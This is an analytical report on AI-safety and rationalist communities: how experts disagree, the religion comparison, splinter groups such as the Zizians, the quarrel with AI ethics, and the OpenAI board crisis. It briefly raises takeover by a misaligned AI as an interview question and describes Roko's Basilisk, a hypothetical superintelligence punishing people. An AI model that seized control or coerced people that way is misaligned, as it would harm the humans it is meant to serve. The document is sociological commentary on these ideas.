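The same interviews, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, are the best record of how far AI safety experts disagreed as the public began to pay attention. The sample was small and deliberately varied, but everyone in it already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, and nobody from MIRI was available to be interviewed.

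| Question | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI resemble today's language models? | 7 roughly yes | 4 roughly no |
| Is takeover by a misaligned AI a plausible route to catastrophe? | 7 accepted it to some degree | 2 disagreed |
| Will progress become extremely fast once AI can do AI research? | 4 likely | 1 unlikely |
| Should governments regulate AI development? | 7 stressed it | 2 unenthusiastic |
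| Should people campaign for a pause? | 1 for | 3 against |

The numbers don't add up to 17 because the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone. Still, with three people opposing a pause for every one who supported it, the field had no agreed position on policy. Interviewees also disagreed about the field's past. Nine thought the community had relied too much on abstract theory. Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists, saying they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Five thought it was probably bad that concern about safety had helped create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

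More recent material also shows a wide range of views, though it is no more representative. Laboratory staff in Palisade Research's filmed interviews gave very different estimates of the chance of extinction. The forum user aog writes in *aog's Shortform* that the people around Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, form their own scene and expect powerful AI to take longer.

The dangers that members discuss have changed too. *From Paperclips to Bombs* compared LessWrong posts from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. It sorted them by how closely their wording resembled sample sentences about abstract dangers, such as an AI that turns all matter into paperclips, or tangible ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. The share about tangible dangers rose after the release. Most people wrote about both kinds, so the change did not come from a split into two camps.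 This is evidence that the community pays attention to events, but people can write about new dangers without worrying any more or less about the old ones.

### Is it a monoculture?

Critics who call AI safety a monoculture mean that its members share so many donors, friends and assumptions that they will tend to make the same mistakes. Some of the evidence comes from insiders such as Alex Altair, an independent researcher, who told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. In the 17 interviews, the most popular research direction was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what is going on inside a neural network. Six people favored it and two opposed it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm "misguided" and blamed it on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. The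 subject was in fashion, but that did not stop people in the field from objecting or changing course. Hendrycks is himself a prominent member, and Google DeepMind later cut back some of its work on the subject.

Funding for AI safety may be less concentrated than it looks, because Coefficient Giving's large share is only of private donations. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy in about 2023, when Britain, Canada, the European Union and others began to pay for safety work, and that people founded a record number of groups in 2024. But a government institute may hire from the same circle, so more funders do not guarantee more variety of opinion.

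AI company employees can also face pressure to sound optimistic. A former OpenAI researcher told the publication Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would become than for claims about its downsides. If several employees of one company all sounded optimistic in public, their views would be no more independent than those of friends who post on the same forum.

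The interviews and forum posts show that members of these communities disagree often, and often in public. But most of these disagreements are between people who already think the danger is serious. Somebody who thinks it is negligible has little reason to join and may not be welcome. Three people from one organisation were behind a new AI startup that alarmed some members. The forum user casebash wrote in *casebash's Shortform* that groups which forecast or test AI need staff with varied opinions to counter bias, but would now have to hire more carefully. Casebash thinks hiring people with varied opinions works only if the less worried among them don't use what they learn to speed AI up. This fear is understandable, but employers who act on it will lose the colleagues most likely to notice a shared mistake.

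Donors have tried to buy criticism with prizes. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed its basic assumptions about AI. It also planned to have superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, judge some of the work. After FTX's bankruptcy, Nick Beckstead, who had announced the prizes, wrote that nobody was likely to be paid. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a smaller essay contest because it thought openness to criticism was good for the communities. It chose six winners from 135 submissions. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 to write up a tournament between experts and forecasters. The number of contest entries shows that people will produce criticism if someone pays for it, but a resulting change in the funder's grants would be stronger evidence that the criticism had an effect.

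Scored forecasts are a stricter check, because they are compared with what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01, and someone who gave it 60 per cent scores 0.16. A lower score is better, and scores over many questions show whose judgement to trust. This works for questions such as whether a model will pass a certain test by December.

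Checking forecasts against outcomes hardly works for p(doom). Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent over the next decade, spread evenly across the years, gives humanity about a 99.0 per cent chance of surviving the coming year. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent, spread the same way, gives it about 99.9 per cent. Another year of survival is therefore only about 1 per cent more likely on the second view than on the first, which is almost no evidence either way. A good record on short-term questions is some reason to listen to a forecaster about extinction, but nobody knows how well the skill carries over.

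Forecasts and prizes also do little to check the field's experiments. In July 2026 Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed eight rules for such work. Researchers would

- register their hypotheses in advance and release code and data, unless publication would be dangerous;
- report failed experiments, funding and conflicts of interest;
- claim no more than the evidence supports;
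- have at least one independent team try to break any major safety result;
- maintain their datasets and models so that others can reuse them;
- publish critical reviews alongside the paper;
- keep an up-to-date record of what they don't know;
- label conjecture clearly and appoint devil's advocates.

Navaie tried out part of the idea on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, which fits the rationalist habit of admitting uncertainty. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main result. With a sample of only ten, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie coded all the papers alone and had no comparison group from the rest of AI research, where replication is rare too.

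Of the eight rules, the one calling for independent attempts to break a result would help most when five reports amount to only one piece of evidence. A second team that starts from the same data and finds no fault adds new evidence, especially if its members wanted to find one. But if only one laboratory adopts the rules, it will publish more slowly than its rivals, as Navaie acknowledges, so journals and funders would probably have to require them.

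## What holds the communities together, and when it does harm

People in AI-risk communities often share friends, employers and sometimes a house, even when they disagree about almost everything. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer in the San Francisco Bay Area, has friends at Anthropic and knows people who see the company as part of the problem. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (May 2026), Brennan describes parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. Such ties have helped members find work and recover from bad periods. But in a few small groups, people had hardly anyone outside the group to tell them they were going wrong.

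### The mission and the texts

The strongest tie is probably the mission. A person who believes that everyone may die, and that very few people are trying to prevent it, has a good reason to stay close to those few. Brennan interviewed Mike Blume for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an investigation published in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025. Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the rationalists. He lived in Benton House, their first group house, and told himself in the mornings that the future of the universe depended on his getting up and learning to program. His mood improved and his life became more stable. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health.

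Believing the stakes are this high is harder on people who can't contribute. Many members lack the skills for technical research or policy work, and an ordinary job can seem pointless to someone who expects extinction soon. Brennan describes people who are rejected repeatedly or drift from one small grant to the next. Some think their depression or poor concentration is stopping them from saving the world, and will try almost anything to fix it.

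Shared reading makes it easier for strangers to become friends. Many rationalists know Yudkowsky's long series of posts, the Sequences, and his *Harry Potter* story. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher at McGill University and Meta, started the story at 14. In The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025), she says it attracts outsiders, such as a gay teenager in Kansas who gets no support from religion. Members also share terms such as "light cone", which in physics is the region of space and time that an event can affect. Rationalists use it for all the future events they might influence. Someone who uses the term correctly has probably read the same posts, so it helps members recognise one another.

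### Lighthaven and the Secular Solstice

Lighthaven is a conference centre in Berkeley with five buildings and a small park, on the site of a former hotel. A company owned by Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, bought it around 2022 for $16.5 million. According to a legal complaint that the Times cites, the money came from Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. Lightcone used Bankman-Fried's contribution as a deposit and later returned it under a court settlement.

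People meet at Lighthaven every Tuesday evening to read and discuss the Sequences. Bloggers come for a conference each spring, and MATS fellows come in the summer. A fellow can study, make friends and meet researchers who may later offer them a job. Joseph, who spent a summer there as a fellow, thinks programmes like MATS matter more than universities for getting into AI safety. Outsiders can't always get in. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, refused the Times a tour.

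The communities also have a holiday. Raymond Arnold, a web developer who now works for Lightcone, held the first Secular Solstice in 2011 with 19 friends in a New York apartment. By December 2025 the Berkeley celebration filled a 490-seat theatre, according to Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday*. A band and a choir of 28 led the songs, and the lights dimmed as the speeches grew darker. At the lowest point Arnold told the audience he didn't think they were going to make it. The later songs were more defiant, and the lights gradually came back.

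A ceremony like this can create what game theorists call common knowledge, which private conversations can't. After Arnold spoke, everyone in the theatre knew that the others had heard him, and knew that the others knew this too. A person who fears extinction may not know how many friends feel the same, so common knowledge makes this frightening subject easier to raise the next day. It can also make dissent harder, because someone who thought Arnold was wrong had just sat among hundreds of people who seemed to agree with him.

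Arnold collected feedback and found that a small minority of members felt alienated or annoyed, while many others found the evening moving or even healing. Anna Tchetchetkine, who works in policy at Google and helps direct the choir, finds the event sacred "in a way" but is less pessimistic than Arnold. Arnold thought it was important to focus on AI pessimism once, but that doing so every year wouldn't be healthy.

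### Friends who are also colleagues

In February 2023 a visitor to Berkeley asked people in its EA and AI alignment circles what they found hard to say there. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people, spoke more casually with about 30, and picked some of the stories because they were surprising, so the stories show what can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

One young safety researcher avoided asking basic questions because possible mentors might think he was stupid and ignore him. Another person suspected that a friend's work at an AI company might end civilisation, but found the thought too awkward to mention. A third had trouble asking whether effective altruism was bad, because most of his friends and colleagues belonged to it and he feared they would drift away if he left. They kept quiet because the same people were their friends, critics and possible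 employers, and none of them described anyone ordering them to conform.

The overlap has benefits too. One graduate had spent years among people who didn't seem to care whether humanity survived, and felt he had come home when he reached Berkeley. Another interviewee met an established professional by chance and was invited to an office party, where leading researchers gave him useful ideas. Without that meeting he might never have heard of the party, and equally able people who didn't know the right person missed out on such opportunities.

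### What strict churches can explain

In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, the economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992) asks why some churches thrive while making strange and burdensome demands, such as odd clothing or a ban on alcohol. He treats a church as a club whose value to each member depends on how much the others put in. Such a club attracts free riders, who enjoy the company but contribute little. A church can't easily measure enthusiasm, but it can demand a visible sacrifice that only enthusiastic people will accept.

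Suppose a club has six keen members, who make an effort, and four half-hearted ones, who don't. If everyone made an effort, membership would be worth 100 points to a keen member and 25 to a half-hearted one. With only six in ten making an effort, it is worth 60 and 15, and everyone stays. The club then demands a sacrifice that takes 30 points from each member. The half-hearted members leave, because they would now lose out even if everyone made an effort. The keen members then get 70 points (100 − 30), up from 60. If the sacrifice took 45 points, they would get only 55 and be worse off than before.

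A sacrifice can also make members put more into the group by making other uses of their time or money less attractive. *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (Everyday Sociology Blog, 2008) sums up the strict church's message as "fish or cut bait". Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory, without a shared creed or identity. Volunteers divided money between a group fund and their own account, and could choose to join groups in which the money they kept earned less. Free riders tended to avoid these groups, and people who joined had more reason to give to the group fund. The mechanism can therefore work without religion, at least among strangers and with small sums.

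Evidence from real secular groups is less encouraging. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected the rules of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Religious communes with a greater number of demanding rules lasted longer, but secular ones did not. According to an Economist passage quoted on Overcoming Bias, the yearly risk of breaking up was as much as four times as high for secular communes as for religious ones. Sosis's explanation is that people accept a demanding rule more readily when they think it is sacred. But Patheos' *Why religious communes succeed and secular ones fail* (2009) notes that 90 per cent of the secular communes had five or fewer demanding rules, while half the religious ones had six or more. With so few very demanding secular communes in the data, we can't tell much about how such a group would fare.

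A later comparison of 11 secular groups, *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018), included four American student fraternities that demanded a lot of their members. Fraternity members did not trust each other significantly more than members of ordinary social clubs did. With so few groups, a modest effect would be easy to miss, but there was no sign of the large effect one might expect from the strict-church model.

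The model fits some choices in AI-risk communities. Matthew Khoriaty, who chose a safety fellowship over Amazon, is unlikely to be half-committed. An effective altruist who pledges a tenth of their income for life has made a similar sacrifice. Leaving can also be hard for someone who moved to Berkeley, made most of their friends there and has a CV that mainly impresses other members.

In other ways the communities are unlike a strict church. They have no central authority that sets rules, admits members or expels them, and anyone can read LessWrong. People mostly move to Berkeley for work, whereas a church's ban on buttons would screen out uncommitted people even if buttons were harmless. Stipends and six-figure salaries also attract ambitious people who may care little about the mission, so money can bring in the free riders a strict church keeps out.

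Some barriers also filter people by taste rather than commitment. *The Optimal Level of Strictness and Congregational Growth* found in American survey data that prohibitions affected a congregation's growth only when they were in line with its pool of potential members. Most rationalists are not religious, so a norm against faith requires no sacrifice from them. In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, a Christian who lives in a rationalist group house and works at an AI safety office explains why he disagrees with the event's overall story. A commenter replied that rejecting faith is an unofficial test for full membership. If so, the test could exclude a dedicated Christian researcher while admitting an atheist who puts in little effort.

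### Is it a religion?

The Times calls Lighthaven a temple and compares the Tuesday readings to Bible study. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, told the paper that religion is "text and story and ritual" and that the rationalists have all three. Members sometimes make such comparisons themselves. Arnold has called himself a "village priest", and a LessWrong user wrote that the Solstice had seemed more like a church service than anything else outside a church.

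Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, takes the comparison further in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. He points to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong user posted in about 2010. In it, a future superintelligence wants to exist as soon as possible, so it punishes everyone who knew it might exist but did not help to build it. Epstein calls this "AI hell". Yudkowsky banned the topic and said it had caused some readers psychological harm. The ban is good evidence that the idea distressed people, but it doesn't show how many accepted the argument.

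Epstein raises the objection that people who discuss such ideas may be half joking. He answers with Mormon Transhumanism, whose leading theologian equates the resurrection of the dead with the technological "singularity". The example shows that some people combine religion with hopes for technology, but it is weak evidence about secular safety researchers who want to prevent a disaster.

An anthropologist who followed discussions on LessWrong noticed the pattern of prophecy in them, a warning of catastrophe combined with moral criticism and a call to act. Some members had already compared the Basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment is infinite. The resemblance to religion is real, but the pattern isn't enough to tell a religion from a public safety campaign, because a flood warning can also combine a forecast, criticism of the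 people who neglected the dam and an instruction to leave.

Rationalists often object that the label lets critics skip the arguments. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD (2025) criticized the Times reporter for pushing the religion angle too hard for a news article. Defenders also point out that members publish their reasons, revise their forecasts and say what evidence would change their minds. Some experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* meet only part of that standard, because they dropped older arguments but stayed worried.

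Researchers could test some of the comparison. Epstein told the Times that cultish religions get people to ignore present problems for the sake of a fantastical future. If this is true of AI-risk communities, people who join should afterwards give less time and money to present problems than similar people who don't join. Researchers could also ask members to write down what would lower their p(doom), then check whether their estimates fall if it happens. They could also count members' close friends outside the community when they join and again some years later.

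Other parts of the comparison with religion are only names. The Times called Lighthaven a "temple", while Alex K. Chen, a longtime member, says some people liken it to a college campus. The choice of word doesn't change what happens there. Apocalyptic language isn't unique to the AI-risk communities either. The religion scholar Robert Geraci says in Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*, a repost of an Associated Press story, that such talk was once very weird and is now "kind of everywhere". He adds that AI executives have a financial reason to say that AGI is close. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic, groups people who fear AI with those who want to speed it up as one "secular religion", but a label that covers both sides can't explain why they disagree.

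### Small groups that went wrong

Brennan's investigation in Asterisk covers about half a dozen small groups around the rationalists that developed very strange beliefs. Some seem to have done no harm. Brennan spoke to ten people with ties to such groups and to others who knew the community's early days. The interviewees included former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child, so Brennan had unusually good access but was far from neutral. Three of the groups described below became destructive, while Benton House was demanding but helped its members.

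| Group | What it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Benton House | A group house for talented young rationalists | Residents learned to drive, wrote posts and found programming jobs |
| Black Lotus | A camp at the Burning Man festival, with ideas from a role-playing game | One interviewee mentioned sexual boundary violations and coercion to take drugs |
| Leverage Research | A research organisation whose staff lived together | Some teams came to believe in demons, and factions fought through occult rituals |
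| The Zizians | A loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists | Brennan links the group to six violent deaths |

The criminal cases concern only the Zizians. By early 2026, prosecutors in three states had charged seven people, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. The cases include a 2022 attack on a California landlord and his killing three years later, days before a shooting in Vermont that killed a US border agent. A lawyer for one defendant said his client was not guilty, and the charges alone do not establish who did what or why.

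Brennan thinks beliefs were the main cause. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, meaning they work out what a belief implies and act on it. They also admire "agency", the willingness to pursue a goal by unusual means. Brennan says the Zizians had argued for years for a version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, under which they should always escalate when someone threatened them. People are less likely to threaten someone they know will always fight back. But the policy can't deter a police officer who has never heard of it, and escalating then only makes a dangerous encounter worse.

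This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the Zizians have no former members for a reporter to interview, and Brennan admits that any account of their inner workings is speculative. One fact in its favour is that the man charged with killing the landlord seems to have had little contact with the group's apparent leader beyond reading her blog, so if he did it, pressure from people around him would be a weak explanation.

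Acting on a long argument is risky even when each step looks sound, because small doubts add up. Ten steps that are each 90 per cent likely to be right leave only about a 35 per cent chance that the conclusion is right. Those odds are acceptable in a philosophy paper but not when deciding whether to hurt someone. Brennan advises readers to be most suspicious when a long chain of reasoning concludes that harming people is acceptable or that nothing else matters. The argument that AI may cause extinction is a long chain with very high stakes, so by Brennan's rule its believers should check each step especially carefully. Brennan nonetheless credits rationalists with warning early about COVID-19 and AI.

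Most rationalists share the same habits of thought but have never joined a destructive group, so beliefs alone can't explain why some do. Isolation helps to explain it. Leverage gave many of its researchers housing, meals, work and something like therapy, and most of them socialised and dated inside the organisation. Teams kept their research secret even from one another, so the sensible teams couldn't correct the others. At Black Lotus, when a follower objected to the leader's behaviour, the leader consulted several others and sent the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. Someone who hears only from one carefully chosen friend can easily think that everyone disagrees with them.

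How members spent their days also mattered. In the groups that went wrong, members held tense conversations, sometimes ten hours long, about one another's motives and feelings. Benton House residents also lived together and thought their work was vital, but they spent their time on skills and projects that could visibly succeed or fail. A similar difference appeared inside Leverage, where a team developing a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal while teams that analysed their own minds did not. This comparison is more convincing than one between different organisations because the teams shared an employer. Still, people may have chosen the inward-looking teams because they were already struggling.

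Many members were in a weak position when they joined. Some were mentally ill, out of work or barely able to pay Bay Area rents, and transgender members had often lost their families' support. The Sequences seem to offer such people a way to both fix their lives and help save humanity. Brennan says Yudkowsky shows little interest in running a cult and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. But readers who arrive looking for an authority may find someone else who wants to be one. Some members still benefited. One Black Lotus member had spent years in a dead-end job before the leader put him in charge of building the camp, and he discovered that he could manage a team of a dozen.

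Nobody knows whether rationalists produce more destructive groups than other communities of the same size. One interviewee suspected that they are merely "more interestingly dysfunctional", since a murder with a philosophical motive gets more attention than an ordinary one. To find out, researchers would have to count destructive groups among rationalists and in a comparable population, perhaps other young newcomers to the Bay Area, using the same definition for both.

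The wider community has little formal power over its splinter groups. It can condemn violence, as AI safety advocates overwhelmingly did after the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's house, but condemnation may not reach people who have stopped talking to outsiders. Brennan suggests that people keep their work, housing and therapy separate and have several friends who aren't rationalists. Friends of someone in a troubled group should stay in touch without attacking the group or making the person defend it. Leverage researchers got tired of justifying their employer at parties, so they went to fewer and lost contact with the people best placed to notice that something was wrong.

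## How the communities divide, and their quarrel with AI ethics

People who compete to advise the public often try to show that they are the real experts and their rivals are not. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn named this "boundary work" in 1983. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science differently depending on his opponent. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and tested its claims when he argued against the clergy, but that scientists sought knowledge for its own sake when he argued against engineers.

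AI-risk communities draw their boundaries in two disputes. They argue with the AI ethics community over which dangers deserve attention, and among themselves over whether to work for the companies that build advanced AI or to oppose them.

### Who gets to define safety

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) write in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that safety and ethics researchers fight over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which conferences carry prestige and which problems deserve money. *Whose Safety?* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who told Rolling Stone, when asked about the risks that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had described in language models, that he thought smarter machines replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. From the other side, a 2023 Nature editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's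 AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

They also disagree about what "safety" should cover. Tech Policy Press points out that a 2022 White House blueprint treated discrimination as a safety problem, while a 2024 California bill dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, challenged the narrower meaning at the AI Safety Summit in 2023. She suggested that explicit deepfakes are existential for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with them.

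Ethics researchers often complain that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI already harms, and some suspect that the warnings are marketing. Safety researchers often complain that much ethics work is too vague to use, because an engineer can't easily turn a demand for "justice" into a change to a model.

### How rarely they work together

Roytburg and Miller (2025) made the best-known measurement of the divide in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about other topics, which left 6,442. A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from that list, and as mixed if they came from both. This gave 2,874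 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones.

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between researchers on the same side. They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and concluded that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two sides.

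The second finding is weaker than it sounds. Roytburg and Miller's figures are for authors, not papers, and the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the bridging paths. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random on the same network, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. A few prolific people connect most of this network, whatever they work on, so the concentration is weak evidence about the quarrel.

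Researchers on the two sides are sometimes closer to each other than to their own colleagues. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, but only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics. The fields are still somewhat separate, since chance would have connected 21.5 per cent of the safety–ethics pairs. But about half the authors in the network had work that matched both the safety and ethics keyword lists.

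Roytburg and Miller's study also covers much more than the AI-risk communities. *Whose Safety?* reclassified 1,882 of the papers they had labelled as safety, using a narrower definition based on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Only 27 per cent still counted as safety, and most of the rest were about ordinary reliability or general machine learning. The study shows that two broad fields seldom collaborate, but it is weaker evidence about people who fear extinction, many of whom publish on forums it left out.

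The fields also differ in what they accept as evidence. *Whose Safety?* found that 94 per cent of safety papers used automated measurements and about 1 per cent used data from human participants, compared with 69 and 10 per cent of ethics papers. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies of people less and to work across disciplines less often. The study recruited mostly through a conference meant to bring the fields together, so the difference may be larger elsewhere.

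### The TESCREAL argument

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Gebru and Émile Torres, is the most ambitious criticism of AI-risk communities. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and singularitarians were early enthusiasts for radical technological change, cosmists hope that humans will spread through space and merge with machines, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

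Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and ideas, and that the ideas descend partly from eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a president of the British Eugenics Society. Early eugenicists treated intelligence as a single quantity by which they could rank people. In Gebru and Torres's view, people who hope to build a superintelligence still rank intelligence this way, but with a machine at the top.

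The argument also concerns how people set priorities, and it doesn't require anyone alive today to be a eugenicist. In 2013 Nick Bostrom considered a future on Earth with at least 10¹⁶ human lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save at least 100 million lives on average (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸). Almost any present injustice looks small by comparison. Gebru and Torres also say that the same vision attracts both people who want to build AGI and people who fear it, which would explain why people who feared AGI helped to start several of the leading companies. Gebru and Torres would rather have engineers build systems with a defined purpose, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

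One objection is that an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also helped to invent correlation and regression, which statisticians still use. Whether developers can control a system more capable than they are is a technical question, and nobody can answer it by examining Huxley's politics.

A second objection is that the bundle groups together people who want opposite things. Some transhumanists want superintelligence as soon as possible, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop it. Hinton, who also warns about AI, spent his career in mainstream computer science. People can also worry about extinction without being longtermists, since it would kill everyone now alive, including the people whom Gebru and Torres most want to protect.

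These objections show that the argument is not a good reason to dismiss the risk, but they are weaker against its account of whose worries get attention. *Whose Safety?*, which builds on Gebru and Torres, found that none of 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract. This is partly because the sorting rules classed most work on bias in language models as ethics. But of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described racial harm as a safety problem in their abstracts, and that count didn't depend on the sorting.

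### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms needs more support than evidence that people discuss both. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* asks whether talk of extinction caused the rise in hype and investment that critics blame on it, or whether ChatGPT caused both. It also asks whether more investment would necessarily take anything away from efforts to address present harms. It concedes that warnings could distract if they are abstract, concern only future systems and play down current problems.

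In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on the public in three preregistered online experiments in 2024. There were 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one style so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

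The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the many hypotheses tested; a low value means chance is an unlikely explanation.

| What participants rated | First test | Repeat in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
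| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only the last row offers any support for the distraction claim, and that effect disappeared in the larger third study. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. These results are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation.

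But a participant can rate both dangers a nine out of concern for each, while legislators and funders have to divide limited time and money. A legislator who holds a hearing on rogue AI can't use the same afternoon for facial recognition, and a funder can't spend the same dollar on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also can't show the effect of years of headlines.

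The evidence on institutions is mixed. According to *Whose Safety?*, safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of papers at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, while ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Safety's growth therefore didn't shrink ethics' share, though ethics might have grown faster without it. Company rules seem closer to what the critics describe. Most AI developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination, with NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. President Biden's executive order on AI covered civil rights and job losses as well as biological threats.

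Much of the private money for AI safety comes from donors who were already worried about extinction and might never have paid for work on discrimination. Researchers could test the claim properly by counting hearings, regulations and grants on present harms before and after extinction became a prominent topic, and comparing countries where this happened at different times.

### Problems both sides study

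Some researchers have tried to show that the two kinds of harm are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that the political and social damage AI already does could make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. If so, reducing present harms would also reduce existential risk.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest starting with problems rather than values. They compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found that researchers in both fields worry about unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and systems that nobody can explain, but for different reasons. Ethics researchers want people rejected by an algorithm to get a usable explanation, while safety researchers want to see inside a model so that they can stop it from failing. The wording of abstracts in the two fields has become more similar, mostly because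 safety papers have moved towards ethics, though AI writing tools may be making all papers sound the same.

Roytburg and Miller have more specific proposals. A shared benchmark could require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. Safety researchers' tools for looking inside models could help auditors find bias. Ethics researchers, who have more experience of involving affected people in design, could help decide which "human values" a system should follow. Conferences could have mixed panels judge joint papers.

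These plans would help researchers who already want to cooperate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left out funding and political philosophy, and acknowledge that money and lobbying may be the main cause of the hostility. A common benchmark wouldn't settle whether anyone should build AGI, a question on which AI-risk communities themselves disagree.

### Working for AI companies or opposing them

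Members who fear the same catastrophe can have different theories of change, or accounts of how their actions would prevent it. Those who work at AI companies usually assume that somebody will build AGI whatever they do, and they would rather have careful people build it. A safety researcher inside a leading company can study the most capable models before their release. The company can also show its rivals that precautions are affordable, an idea Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Officials may also listen to people who build the technology.

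Opponents reply that a careful company still adds money, talent and competition to the race, and that its safety research can also improve products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research by Paul Christiano and others, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT. Employees also find it harder to object because they own shares and don't want to let down their colleagues. Opponents therefore want laws or treaties that bind every company, and try to win them through public pressure and alliances with unions and religious groups.

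A made-up example shows what they disagree about. Suppose a careless company would cause a catastrophe 30 per cent of the time if it built AGI first, and a careful one 10 per cent of the time. If the careful company enters the race and has a one-in-four chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 30 to 25 per cent (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 30). But if its entry makes everyone hurry and adds seven percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk rises to 32 per cent. Nobody has measured how much the chance of a careful winner lowers the risk, or how much the hurry raises it.

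This dispute also involves boundary work. Critics accuse companies of "safetywashing", or passing off ordinary product improvements as progress on safety, and so deny that some company staff are safety researchers. Company staff can answer that people who have never worked on a large model don't know which rules would help.

### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI once seemed to have an answer to the opponents, because a non-profit board controlled the company and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. A third, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist.

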